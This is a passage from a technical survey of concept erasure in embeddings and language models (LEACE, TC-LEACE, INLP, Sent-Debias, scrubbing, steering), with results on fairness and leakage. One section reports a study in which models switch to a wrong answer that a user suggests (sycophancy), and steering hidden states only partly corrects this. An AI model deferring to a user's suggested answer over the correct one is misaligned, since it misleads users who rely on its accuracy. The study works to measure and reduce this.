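Guardedness over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. This happens only if the two shares are equal, so gender and profession are not associated, or if $a = b$, so the score does not distinguish nurses from engineers on average. In the example, keeping only the profession coordinate leaves a difference of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ between women and men.

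This conflict follows from the goal, so a better eraser cannot avoid it. SPLINCE, for instance, preserves the covariance with the task label by design, so it must leave conditional leakage whenever the task and the attribute are associated. Without an association, the two guarantees are compatible, but LEACE may still fail to provide both because it deletes only one direction for a binary attribute, and gender may lie along one direction among nurses and another among engineers.

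Making the vectors fully independent of gender, as the nonlinear methods in the previous section try to do, does not help either, because the same argument applies to the average of any function of a score, linear or not. So if gender and profession are associated, vectors that are independent of gender but still informative about profession must reveal gender within at least one profession.

Even when gender and profession are not associated, an edited vector that is independent of gender can still reveal it within each profession. Suppose gender and profession are independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and the edited vector is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The vector is 1 half the time for both women and men, so on its own it reveals nothing about gender. But anyone who also knows the profession can work out the gender with certainty.

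### Who bears the cost

Equalising the groups' averages also makes the task harder, mainly for people who fit the association. In the example, nurses and engineers were originally 2 apart on the first coordinate. After LEACE, with $\beta = 0.8$, a female nurse and a male engineer are $2(1-\beta) = 0.4$ apart, while a male nurse and a female engineer are $2(1+\beta) = 3.6$ apart.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives a similar rule for AUROC. It assumes that scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in every subgroup, that the task is equally easy for both groups, and that the edit only shifts the groups relative to each other. Let $A$ be the task AUROC among people of the same group and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. After the edit, the AUROC is

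$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big((1+\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

for pairs that follow the association and for pairs that go against it.

For the X-rays, suppose $A = 0.90$, so $\Phi^{-1}(A) = 1.28$. A pair that follows the association consists of an image with both pneumothorax and a tube and an image with neither. The AUROC on these pairs falls to $\Phi(0.23 \times 1.28)$, or about 0.62. On the reverse pairs, it rises to $\Phi(1.77 \times 1.28)$, or about 0.99. The loss outweighs the gain because 39% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient follow the association and fewer than 1% go against it.

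The formula needs only measurements from the unedited vectors, so one can estimate the drop in AUROC before editing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested a version that allows the task to be easier for one group than for the other. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, this version predicted the drop in AUROC on pairs of examples from different groups to within about 0.003 on average. It applies only to linear task models, and it greatly overestimated the drop for neural networks.

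### TC-LEACE

Because the two guarantees cannot be had together, the paper proposes an eraser that provides the within-label guarantee. Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) computes the covariance between the vectors and the attribute separately for each task label. It then deletes the resulting directions (at most two for a binary task and attribute) as LEACE does, so it makes the smallest average change of any linear edit that meets the within-label condition.

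In the example, gender lies along the second coordinate in both professions. TC-LEACE turns $(t,\,g)$ into $(t,\,0.8t)$, which depends only on profession. Male and female nurses become identical, and the distance between nurses and engineers on the first coordinate doesn't change.

TC-LEACE gives up the guarantee for the dataset as a whole. Women still average 0.8 on the first coordinate and men −0.8, so a classifier given only the edited vectors can predict gender correctly 90% of the time. TC-LEACE is therefore suitable only when it is acceptable to infer the attribute from the task label, for example because the recipient receives the label anyway.

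Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled with both the task and the attribute, with enough examples of each combination. Once fitted, it requires no labels, because it applies the same map to every vector. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* instead fits a separate LEACE map for each task label. The true label is unknown when that system runs, so it has to use a predicted label to choose the map.

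### Results on X-rays and faces

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* fitted the erasers on some patients and tested them on others, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The attacker in each of the first two rows is the better of a logistic regression and a neural network. All figures are AUROCs.

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker sees only the vectors | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
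| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker who sees only the vectors scores 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives (calculated from unrounded percentages). The simple audit would therefore show no leak, but an attacker who also knows the diagnosis still detects tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.

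TC-LEACE leaks about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis, but the linear classifier for pneumothorax loses only 0.042 with TC-LEACE, compared with 0.176 with LEACE. An audit of the whole dataset would still rate TC-LEACE as leakier, because it leaves the link between tube and diagnosis visible. A neural network loses at most 0.021 with either method, so the choice hardly matters to a recipient who uses one. The small loss also shows that LEACE mostly hides the task information from linear classifiers without removing it.

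The conflict between the two guarantees explains only part of the leakage that remains. A follow-up experiment fitted each eraser on the same vectors that were released, which removes most of the estimation error. With LEACE, a linear attacker still reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. TC-LEACE reduced these figures to 0.502 and 0.483. A neural network reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE, so most of the remaining information is nonlinear, which neither method is designed to remove.

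Estimation error also matters in practice. Only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax, so TC-LEACE had about 100 examples for estimating one of its two directions in 768 dimensions. On new patients without pneumothorax, the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 versus 0.608).

Some edits make conditional leakage worse. The paper also tested regressing the vectors on the attribute and keeping the residuals. For a binary attribute, this is the same edit as Oracle LEACE, which subtracts each group's mean. Within a diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes from 0.877 to 0.944. To see how this can happen in the nurse example, suppose the embedding has only the profession coordinate, with male and female nurses both at 1. Women average 0.8 and men −0.8, so subtracting these means moves female nurses to 0.2 and male nurses to 1.8.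 The edit has added gender information among nurses that the original vectors did not contain.

To see whether the results generalise, the paper used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". It tested four image models on 85 pairs of labels, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as the protected attribute. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label detected the attribute with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model, and 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of the leakage was again nonlinear. On vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579.

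TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only for strongly associated labels. In the most strongly associated third of label pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on pairs from different groups. In the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. Across all 85 label pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for a large benefit in practice therefore comes mainly from one pair of labels at one hospital.

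### Surgeons and nurses

Pont and Garth measured the same problem on biographies of surgeons and nurses. Gender and profession match the stereotype in 88% of these biographies. They tuned every eraser so that a linear probe on the whole dataset predicted gender with less than 55% accuracy, then trained separate linear probes on the surgeons and on the nurses. The gender figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for women and men, so 50% is chance. KRaM and Obliviator are neural erasers, and the rest use projections.

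| | Accuracy at predicting profession | Gender, probes within each profession |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.8% | 99.3% |
| LEACE | 76.6% | 97.5% |
| SPLINCE | 76.5% | 97.3% |
| R-LACE | 76.6% | 97.5% |
| LEOPARD | 76.6% | 97.5% |
| Obliviator | 75.1% | 93.2% |
| INLP | 71.7% | 88.8% |
| KRaM | 68.2% | 79.4% |

LEACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling surgeons from nurses by 20 points, yet a linear probe given the profession could still recover the protected attribute almost as well as before. The methods that hid the attribute better from this probe also lowered the classifier's accuracy more.

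Pont and Garth reduced the loss in profession accuracy by first passing the vectors through a small neural network trained to make gender and profession overlap less. Adding this step before LEACE raised accuracy at predicting profession to 94.7%, but the probes within each profession still predicted gender with 97.9% accuracy. The impossibility result implies some leakage of this kind when profession stays linearly predictable, but not this much.

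### Probes that learn the task instead of the attribute

Methods that find their directions by training a probe have a further problem, because the probe may rely on task information it doesn't need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even if the attribute has its own coordinates and these alone give perfect accuracy.

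For example, suppose the first coordinate represents profession and the second represents gender. Female nurses are at $(1,1)$ and male engineers at $(-1,-1)$. The rarer cases have more extreme gender coordinates, with female engineers at $(-1,3)$ and male nurses at $(1,-3)$. The second coordinate alone identifies everyone's gender, but a support vector machine trained to predict gender maximizes the gap between women and men. The nearest people are 1 from the boundary if it uses only the second coordinate, and 1.41 if it weights both equally. It therefore uses profession as well, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

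INLP would then delete the direction $(1,1)$, which moves both the female nurses and the male engineers to $(0,0)$. These are the two largest groups, and the embeddings would no longer distinguish them even though they differ in both gender and profession. The edit would also make a classifier that reads profession from the first coordinate depend on gender, which it previously ignored. It would label a female nurse at $(1,2)$ an engineer, because she moves to $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, but it would still label the male nurses correctly, because they end up at $(2,-2)$.

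Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained not to use the attribute. A good eraser should not change these classifiers' predictions. With artificial text, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing, and it did so faster when the task and the attribute were more strongly correlated. In one experiment on real text, the task was to recognise contradictions between sentences, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy again fell to chance, except when the task and the attribute were uncorrelated.

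Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy dropped did not solve the problem. On the artificial text, when the attribute and task labels agreed in 80% of examples, changing the attribute after this early stop shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. These results also cast doubt on amnesic probing, which would lead to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the attribute. Comparing INLP with deleting random directions would not reveal the mistake, because random directions rarely overlap with those used for the task.

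The experiments put INLP at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers kept the task classifier fixed while the vectors changed, whereas *Null It Out* retrains the last layer. They also trained the probes on data in which the task and the attribute were correlated, without the refinement that uses one task label at a time, even though they define a clean probe as one trained on examples that share a task label. In the example, a probe trained only on nurses would have to use the second coordinate, because the first is constant.

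As another remedy, *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) proposes estimating the attribute's and the task's directions together and requiring them to be orthogonal. This would work in the example, where gender and profession have separate coordinates. If the true directions overlap, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, because the estimates have to be orthogonal. Holstege and colleagues add that earlier methods that protect the task by deleting a different subspace all give up linear guardedness over the whole dataset.

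## Editing the token embeddings and layers of language models

In the experiments so far, a classifier or similarity search usually received the edited vectors directly. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the vectors first pass through more layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then computes new features of each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's existing vector, so later layers may compute an attribute again after it has been erased.

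### How an erased attribute can return

If an edit hides an attribute only from linear probes, the feed-forward network can make it linearly detectable again. In the earlier example, LEACE leaves group A at −2 and 2 and group B at −0.5 and 0.5. A feed-forward network can compute $|x|$ by adding the positive part of $x$ to the positive part of $-x$. Group A averages 2 on this new feature and group B averages 0.5, so a linear probe can detect the group one layer later.

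Attention can reintroduce a deleted attribute from other words. Deleting the direction he − she from the whole token table makes the embeddings of "he" and "she" identical, because it removes the difference between them. But "Mary" and "John" still differ in other directions, and attention can pass that difference to "nurse" in the same sentence. If the model also uses the edited table at its output, "he" and "she" get the same score in every context, apart from any constant the output layer adds for each token.

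The place of the edit determines which of these routes stay open:

| Place of the edit | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | No token enters the model with a component along the deleted direction | Gender in other directions, which later layers can combine with context |
| One layer | With LEACE, the attribute is linearly guarded at that layer | Later layers can rebuild it |
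| Every layer | With LEACE, the attribute is linearly guarded wherever the eraser acts | Each layer can still use nonlinear traces |
| Final sentence vector | A linear classifier trained on the vector can't use the attribute | Nonlinear classifiers, and any fine-tuning of the model after the edit |

### Projecting the token table

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference to compare edits at different depths. They generated more than two million sentence pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so an ideal system would give "neutral" a probability of 1.

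Two of their systems used contextual embeddings. ELMo produces three vectors for each word. The first is static because it depends only on the word's spelling, and a recurrent network computes the other two from the sentence. In BERT, which is a transformer, they edited only the token embedding table. The results below show the average probability of "neutral" before and after projection, with random directions as a control.

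| | Unedited | Gender direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| ELMo, all three layers | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| ELMo, first layer only | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| BERT token table, edited after fine-tuning | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.398 |
| BERT token table, edited before fine-tuning | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.338 |

With ELMo, editing only the first layer worked better than editing all three, and the order of the steps may explain why. The all-layer version applied the projection after ELMo had computed all three vectors, so the upper layers had already used the gender information in the first. The one-layer version applied it before ELMo computed the upper layers.

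Order also mattered for BERT. Dev and colleagues found that editing the token table only at test time, after fine-tuning, did not help. Applying the projection during fine-tuning as well raised the neutral probability to 0.516, and accuracy on ordinary inference questions stayed at 90.2%. The size of this gain is uncertain. Dev and colleagues call the effect of removing random directions negligible, but in the last row it lowered the score by 0.083, almost as much as removing the gender direction raised it.

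The method failed on ELMo for nationality and religion. Deleting a nationality direction from GloVe raised the neutral probability from 0.713 to 0.808, but deleting one from ELMo's first layer lowered it from 0.698 to 0.624. Dev and colleagues suggest that ELMo's upper layers may reintroduce the bias from context, or that the edit may distort other information. They did not test either explanation. They did not try the method on BERT, because its token table has no single row for words such as "Kosovar".

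### Sent-Debias

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, which a classifier can then use. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to such vectors. Their method, Sent-Debias, has four steps:

1. Choose word pairs such as he–she, or triples such as church–mosque–synagogue.
2. Find natural sentences that contain one of the words, and make a copy with the other word in its place.
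3. Encode all the sentences and compute the principal components of the differences between versions.
4. Delete the top $k$ components from every new sentence vector.

The components are computed from the vectors $a_i - \mu_i$ and $b_i - \mu_i$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the vectors of the two versions of sentence $i$ and $\mu_i$ is their mean.

The paper's main formula instead subtracts from each vector the mean of all sentences of the same gender. Taken literally, this would remove the gender difference the method is meant to find. If every female version of a sentence differed from its male version by the same vector, the subtraction would make the two sets identical, and the components would capture topic and style instead of gender. The paper's summary of the algorithm appears to subtract the mean of each pair, as hard debiasing does, and that is the version to follow.

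Sent-Debias leaves out two steps of hard debiasing, equalising pairs and separating neutral items from gendered ones, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Its projection therefore also changes sentences such as "she gave birth to me", whose gender is part of their meaning.

Liang and colleagues measured the result with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies WEAT to words placed in simple sentences such as "This is a nurse". Across six gender tests on BERT, the average absolute effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.256 when they estimated the subspace from natural sentences, and to 0.298 when they used simple templates. Using more sentences, or sentences from more varied sources, generally lowered the effect size further.

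The individual results behind the average were uneven. The association of male and female names with career and family fell from 0.477 to −0.096, but when the test used words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, the score went from 0.108 to −0.437, a stronger association in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so Liang and colleagues had to estimate the subspace again for each task, and results varied there too. In a model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question, the score on one test of the association between gender and science and art went from −0.087 to 0.716.

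Task accuracy fell moderately, from 92.7% to 89.1% for classifying film reviews and from 91.3% to 90.6% for matching questions with answers. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since the labels in sentiment datasets can correlate with gender.

### Does it work across models and attributes?

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared Sent-Debias and INLP with three other methods. To fit INLP, they trained classifiers to tell whether a Wikipedia sentence contained male words, female words or neither. They measured bias with SEAT and StereoSet, a benchmark that tests a language model's predictions. For a sentence such as "our housekeeper is ...", StereoSet compares the probabilities of a completion that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotyped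 completion the higher probability, and 50% is ideal.

| StereoSet score | Unedited | Sent-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 60.3% | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2, gender | 62.7% | 56.1% | 60.2% |
| BERT, race | 57.0% | 57.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2, race | 58.9% | 56.4% | 59.0% |

Both methods reduced gender stereotypes, but INLP did not reduce racial ones, and Sent-Debias reduced them only in GPT-2. BERT's SEAT results were similar. INLP cut the average effect size for gender from 0.620 to 0.204 and Sent-Debias cut it to 0.434, but neither changed the average for race by more than 0.02. GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT even before the edit, although it did on StereoSet, so a low SEAT score is poor evidence that a model is unbiased. SEAT scores are also hard to compare across papers. Liang et al. and Meade et al. both tested the same size of BERT on six gender tests,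 but they reported averages of 0.354 and 0.620 respectively for the unedited model.

Lower StereoSet scores are also ambiguous, because a model that chose at random would score 50%, the same as an unbiased one. Meade and colleagues found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which makes it hard to tell whether a method removed stereotypes or just damaged the model. The method that did best overall, Self-Debias, prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, identifies which words become likely, and lowers their probabilities in the real output, without editing any vectors.

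These models are now old, but Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found much the same pattern in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They applied Sent-Debias and INLP to BERT and to two BabyLMs, which are similar models trained on about 100 million words, and averaged scores on StereoSet and a second benchmark of stereotyped sentences. Both methods lowered this average in all three models when fitted to gender. INLP fitted to race did not lower it and made the models less accurate.

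The study also found that, across 16 standard language models, bias scores correlated at 0.75 with performance on tests of grammar and world knowledge, so an edit that makes a model worse might be expected to lower its bias score too. But in one of the BabyLMs, gender INLP lowered bias and improved performance, which damage alone would not explain. Trhlik and colleagues think the model had overfitted its small training corpus and that INLP acted as regularisation. In that case, deleting random directions might also improve performance, as it did for word similarity in GloVe.

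### Erasing an attribute from one layer

The clearest demonstration that later layers can restore an erased property comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a transformer with the same kind of layers as a language model, but trained on images and other measurements of the sky. They erased a physical property, how widely a galaxy's light is spread, rather than a social attribute.

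Zhang and colleagues used LEACE to erase this property from the output of the first of 12 layers. Before the edit, a linear probe on the average of all the tokens' vectors explained 90.3% of the property's variance, and afterward it explained none. After the attention step of the next layer, the probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model.

Some of the recovered information may never have been removed from the individual tokens. If a property raises one token's coordinate and lowers another's by the same amount, the average stays the same. Attention gives tokens different weights, so it can make the difference detectable again. Anyone who erases an attribute from an averaged vector should therefore also probe the individual tokens.

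The edit still affected the model. At the end of the network, a linear probe explained 86.5% of the variance in galaxies' redshift, which indicates their distance, down from 91.8% before the edit. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered this by only about one percentage point. The restored property was therefore not a full substitute for the original, even though a probe could read it almost equally well.

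Evidence from text is less direct. ELMo's results for nationality would fit the same explanation, but Dev and colleagues measured only the system's final inferences. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and let the remaining layers run. Word prediction changed only mildly until layer 8, and editing layer 11 of 12 caused the largest drop. They concluded that BERT uses parts of speech mainly in layer 11. But an edit in an early layer also leaves more layers that could rebuild what it removed, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

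A related mistake is to edit the component where a probe works best. Each layer of AION-1 has 12 attention heads, separate units that gather information from other tokens. One head in the first layer encoded the spread of a galaxy's light much better than the others, yet switching it off barely changed the predicted redshifts. The other 11 heads together contained just as much information about the spread.

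### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can rebuild an attribute, one can erase it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. INLP is unsuitable for concept scrubbing because it deletes far more directions at each layer than LEACE does, enough to turn the model's output into gibberish.

If we fit an eraser to each layer's vectors in one run of the original model and then switch on all the erasers together, they can fail because each edit changes the vectors that later layers produce. Suppose the two groups' means differ by $(1,0)$ at the first layer. The second layer keeps this difference and adds $(0,1)$, which it computes from a nonlinear trace of the group that the first eraser leaves in place. In the original model, the means at the second layer differ by $(1,1)$, so an eraser fitted there by Mean Projection deletes that direction. But once the first eraser is active, the difference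 at the second layer is only $(0,1)$. Deleting the $(1,1)$ direction from it leaves $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, and a linear probe can still separate the groups.

Concept scrubbing therefore fits the erasers in order:

1. Compute the first layer's input for every example and fit LEACE to it.
2. Apply the eraser and run the layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit the next eraser to the result, and continue to the last layer.

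In the example, the second eraser now finds the difference $(0,1)$ and deletes it. Fitting the erasers this way requires either storing every example's hidden states, which took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments, or recomputing the earlier layers each time.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method by removing part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They scored the models' text predictions in bits per byte, where lower is better. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also scored a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

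| Bits per byte | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random deletion made no difference to LLaMA and little to Pythia, so the models seem to depend heavily on information about parts of speech. But SAL did far more harm than LEACE, even though both remove all linear information about parts of speech, so the difference must come from what else each method changes. Nobody retrained the later layers, so vectors far from their usual positions can disrupt those layers even if the vectors still contain the necessary information.

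LEACE probably causes some of this damage too. In two of the four models in the table, it made predictions worse than those based on token frequencies alone, which is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information. The random control may also be too mild, because random directions tend to miss the few directions along which hidden states vary most.

Scrubbing gender might disrupt the model less, since a binary attribute requires deleting only one direction per layer. But the experiment does not show that scrubbing gender would make a model's output fairer. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts that check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. Scrubbing also leaves nonlinear traces that each layer can use before the next eraser acts, and no eraser edits the last layer's output.

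### Subtracting a direction at run time

Recent work on large models often uses a simpler edit, called steering, which subtracts a fixed vector from the hidden states while the model runs. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to biases caused by misleading cues in a prompt, such as a user adding "I think the answer is C" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B.

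They collected questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. With the cue, the model sometimes switched to the suggested answer and sometimes kept the right one. The direction $d$ is the difference between the average hidden states in these two cases, scaled to length 1. At run time, they replaced the last token's hidden state $x$ at every layer with

$$x' = x - \alpha d,$$

using the part of $d$ that belongs to that layer. For each model, they chose the strength $\alpha$ that corrected the most errors while preserving at least 90% of the answers that had been right despite the cue.

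Steering can change what a model does, but unlike projection, it does not erase information. Suppose hidden states that lead to the wrong answer have a component of 3 along $d$, and those that lead to the right answer have a component of 1. Projection changes both components to 0. Steering by subtracting $2d$ changes them to 1 and −1, which are still 2 apart, so a linear probe at that layer separates the states as well as before.

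The table shows the results for five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on datasets that had not contributed to the direction.

| | Errors corrected | Right answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% |

Editing along a random direction with the same strength corrected fewer than 5% of errors in every model, so the choice of direction matters. However, the original edit left most errors uncorrected and reduced accuracy on prompts without any cue to between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% for the random direction.

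A direction fitted to one type of cue also works less well on other types. At the strength that corrected the most errors in Llama, a direction fitted to the same type of cue corrected 29.2% of errors, while directions fitted to other types corrected 21.9% on average. The directions for two similar cues, a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, even pointed partly opposite ways in Llama, with a cosine of −0.25.

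Gupta and colleagues also found that a direction may not carry over from one version of a model to another. Before instruction tuning, the original Llama switched to the suggested answer on only 11 questions, compared with about 5,950 for the tuned version. The original model's weak internal signal for the cue had little in common with the tuned model's direction. As with Sent-Debias, one has to estimate the direction again after further training.

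These cues are not protected attributes, so the results are weak evidence of how well steering would work for race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) addresses race and gender bias directly, including in hiring. Gupta and colleagues also required the model to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. In a pilot test that let models reason first, the direction was much weaker and almost unrelated to the original one. A direction estimated from immediate answers may therefore be of little use in models that reason before they answer.

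## Effects on the decisions of classifiers

People usually erase gender from an embedding to make a system's decisions fairer, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Some edits have halved a classifier's gender gaps, though retraining the classifier can bring much of the gap back. Other edits have made decisions less fair.

### Equal prediction rates and equal error rates

A classifier has equal prediction rates, or statistical parity, if it gives a label to the same share of women and men. It has equal error rates if it makes mistakes equally often for women and men who have the same true label. The TPR gap measures one part of the latter. For a profession $y$, it is the difference between the shares of women and men in that profession whom the classifier recognises:

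$$\text{GAP}_y = P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y,\ \text{woman}) - P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y,\ \text{man}).$$

If a classifier recognises 80% of female surgeons and 90% of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −0.10. To combine a set $C$ of professions into one number, researchers often take the root mean square (RMS):

$$\text{GAP}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \text{GAP}_y^2}.$$

Squaring prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.1 but an RMS of 0.19.

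Linear guardedness can limit how much a linear classifier's prediction rates differ between groups. Suppose half of the people are women, and a linear classifier labels a share $p$ of the women and $q$ of the men as nurses. Someone who guesses "woman" for everyone labelled a nurse and "man" for everyone else is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p-q)$. If no linear classifier can guess gender more than $\varepsilon$ better than chance, $p$ and $q$ can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a bound of this kind. The bound assumes a limit on the accuracy of linear classifiers, so it does not cover LEACE, whose guarantee concerns only convex losses.

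Guardedness does not limit the TPR gap. In the earlier example of nurses and engineers, LEACE placed female nurses at 0.2, male nurses at 1.8, male engineers at −0.2 and female engineers at −1.8. A classifier that labels everyone above 0 a nurse recognises all the nurses, so the TPR gap is zero. Raising the threshold to 1 without changing the vectors makes the classifier recognise every male nurse and no female nurse, so the gap becomes −1. *Null It Out* acknowledges that its method does not guarantee equal error rates, but argues that hiding gender tends to reduce the gap in practice.

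### The biographies benchmark

Researchers usually test that argument on about 393,000 short web biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. *Null It Out* trained a classifier to predict the profession and applied INLP to three representations of the text. The last two columns show how strongly the TPR gap in favour of women correlates with the share of women in a profession.

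| | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, INLP | RMS gap, unedited | RMS gap, INLP | Correlation, unedited | Correlation, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 | 0.894 | 0.670 |
| fastText word vectors, summed | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.896 | 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 | 0.883 | 0.470 |

For BERT, INLP cut the gap by almost half and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The remaining errors were also less correlated with stereotypes. An older remedy, removing names and pronouns from the text, had left that correlation at 0.71 for word vectors, so INLP did better without changing the text.

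Haghighatkhah and colleagues achieved similar results on BERT with one Mean Projection per profession. They reported 75.2% accuracy and a gap of 0.083, compared with 74.7% and 0.065 for INLP. That INLP gap is well below the 0.095 in the table, so small differences between methods mean little.

Chance also inflates the RMS, because every profession counts equally, however rare. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) count only 136 rappers of the less common gender in the dataset. A test set with a quarter of the biographies would contain about 34 of them, so their true positive rate would have a standard error of up to 0.09. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also report a gap of 0.001 for word counts after Mean Projection. This is less than the rappers alone would usually add to the RMS by chance, so the figure may be an error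 or a different measure.

### Refitting the classifier

On BERT vectors, LEACE loses about two thirds of its reduction in the RMS gap when the profession classifier is refitted to the edited vectors. Before refitting, it seems to offer a better trade-off than INLP. *LEACE* reports that the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. After refitting, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

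The paper's description of the first classifier is ambiguous, but the contrast with refitting suggests that it was trained on the unedited vectors. If so, LEACE removed the gender signal that the classifier relied on without replacing it. A refitted classifier can learn to use other signals that improve accuracy, including the gender information that LEACE leaves within each profession, because its training objective has no penalty for the gap.

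INLP also retrains the last layer, yet its gap was only 0.095. One likely reason is that INLP trained its gender classifiers within one profession at a time, so it targeted the information that matters for the TPR gap. It also deleted many more directions, which would explain its greater loss of accuracy.

A company that applies LEACE to the inputs of an existing classifier without retraining it may get a gap like 0.084. Someone who publishes edited embeddings for others to train on should expect one closer to 0.158. Routine retraining can also move a system from the lower figure to the higher one without any change to the eraser, so a gap measured before retraining is a poor guide to the gap afterwards.

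Retraining a classifier can also restore bias when developers have edited the training data instead of the vectors. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on biographies after discarding examples until each profession had as many women as men. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women in a profession fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but rose to 0.70 after they retrained only the classification layer. A probe could extract gender from the model's vectors almost as easily as before the balancing, so a new layer could still use that information. Removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to extract. It lowered the correlation only to 0.70, but retraining then barely changed it (0.71).

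### How hard debiasing can widen the gap

Editing static word vectors can increase the TPR gap even without a rebound. Prost and colleagues trained a neural network to predict professions from biographies, using several versions of GloVe. They averaged the absolute gaps over professions instead of taking the RMS, so their figures are not comparable with those above. They also trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the network's final vector for each biography.

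| | Profession accuracy | Average TPR gap | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words removed from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| All words projected, pairs equalised | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| All words projected only | 81.5% | 0.103 | – |
| Pairs equalised only | 81.7% | 0.080 | – |

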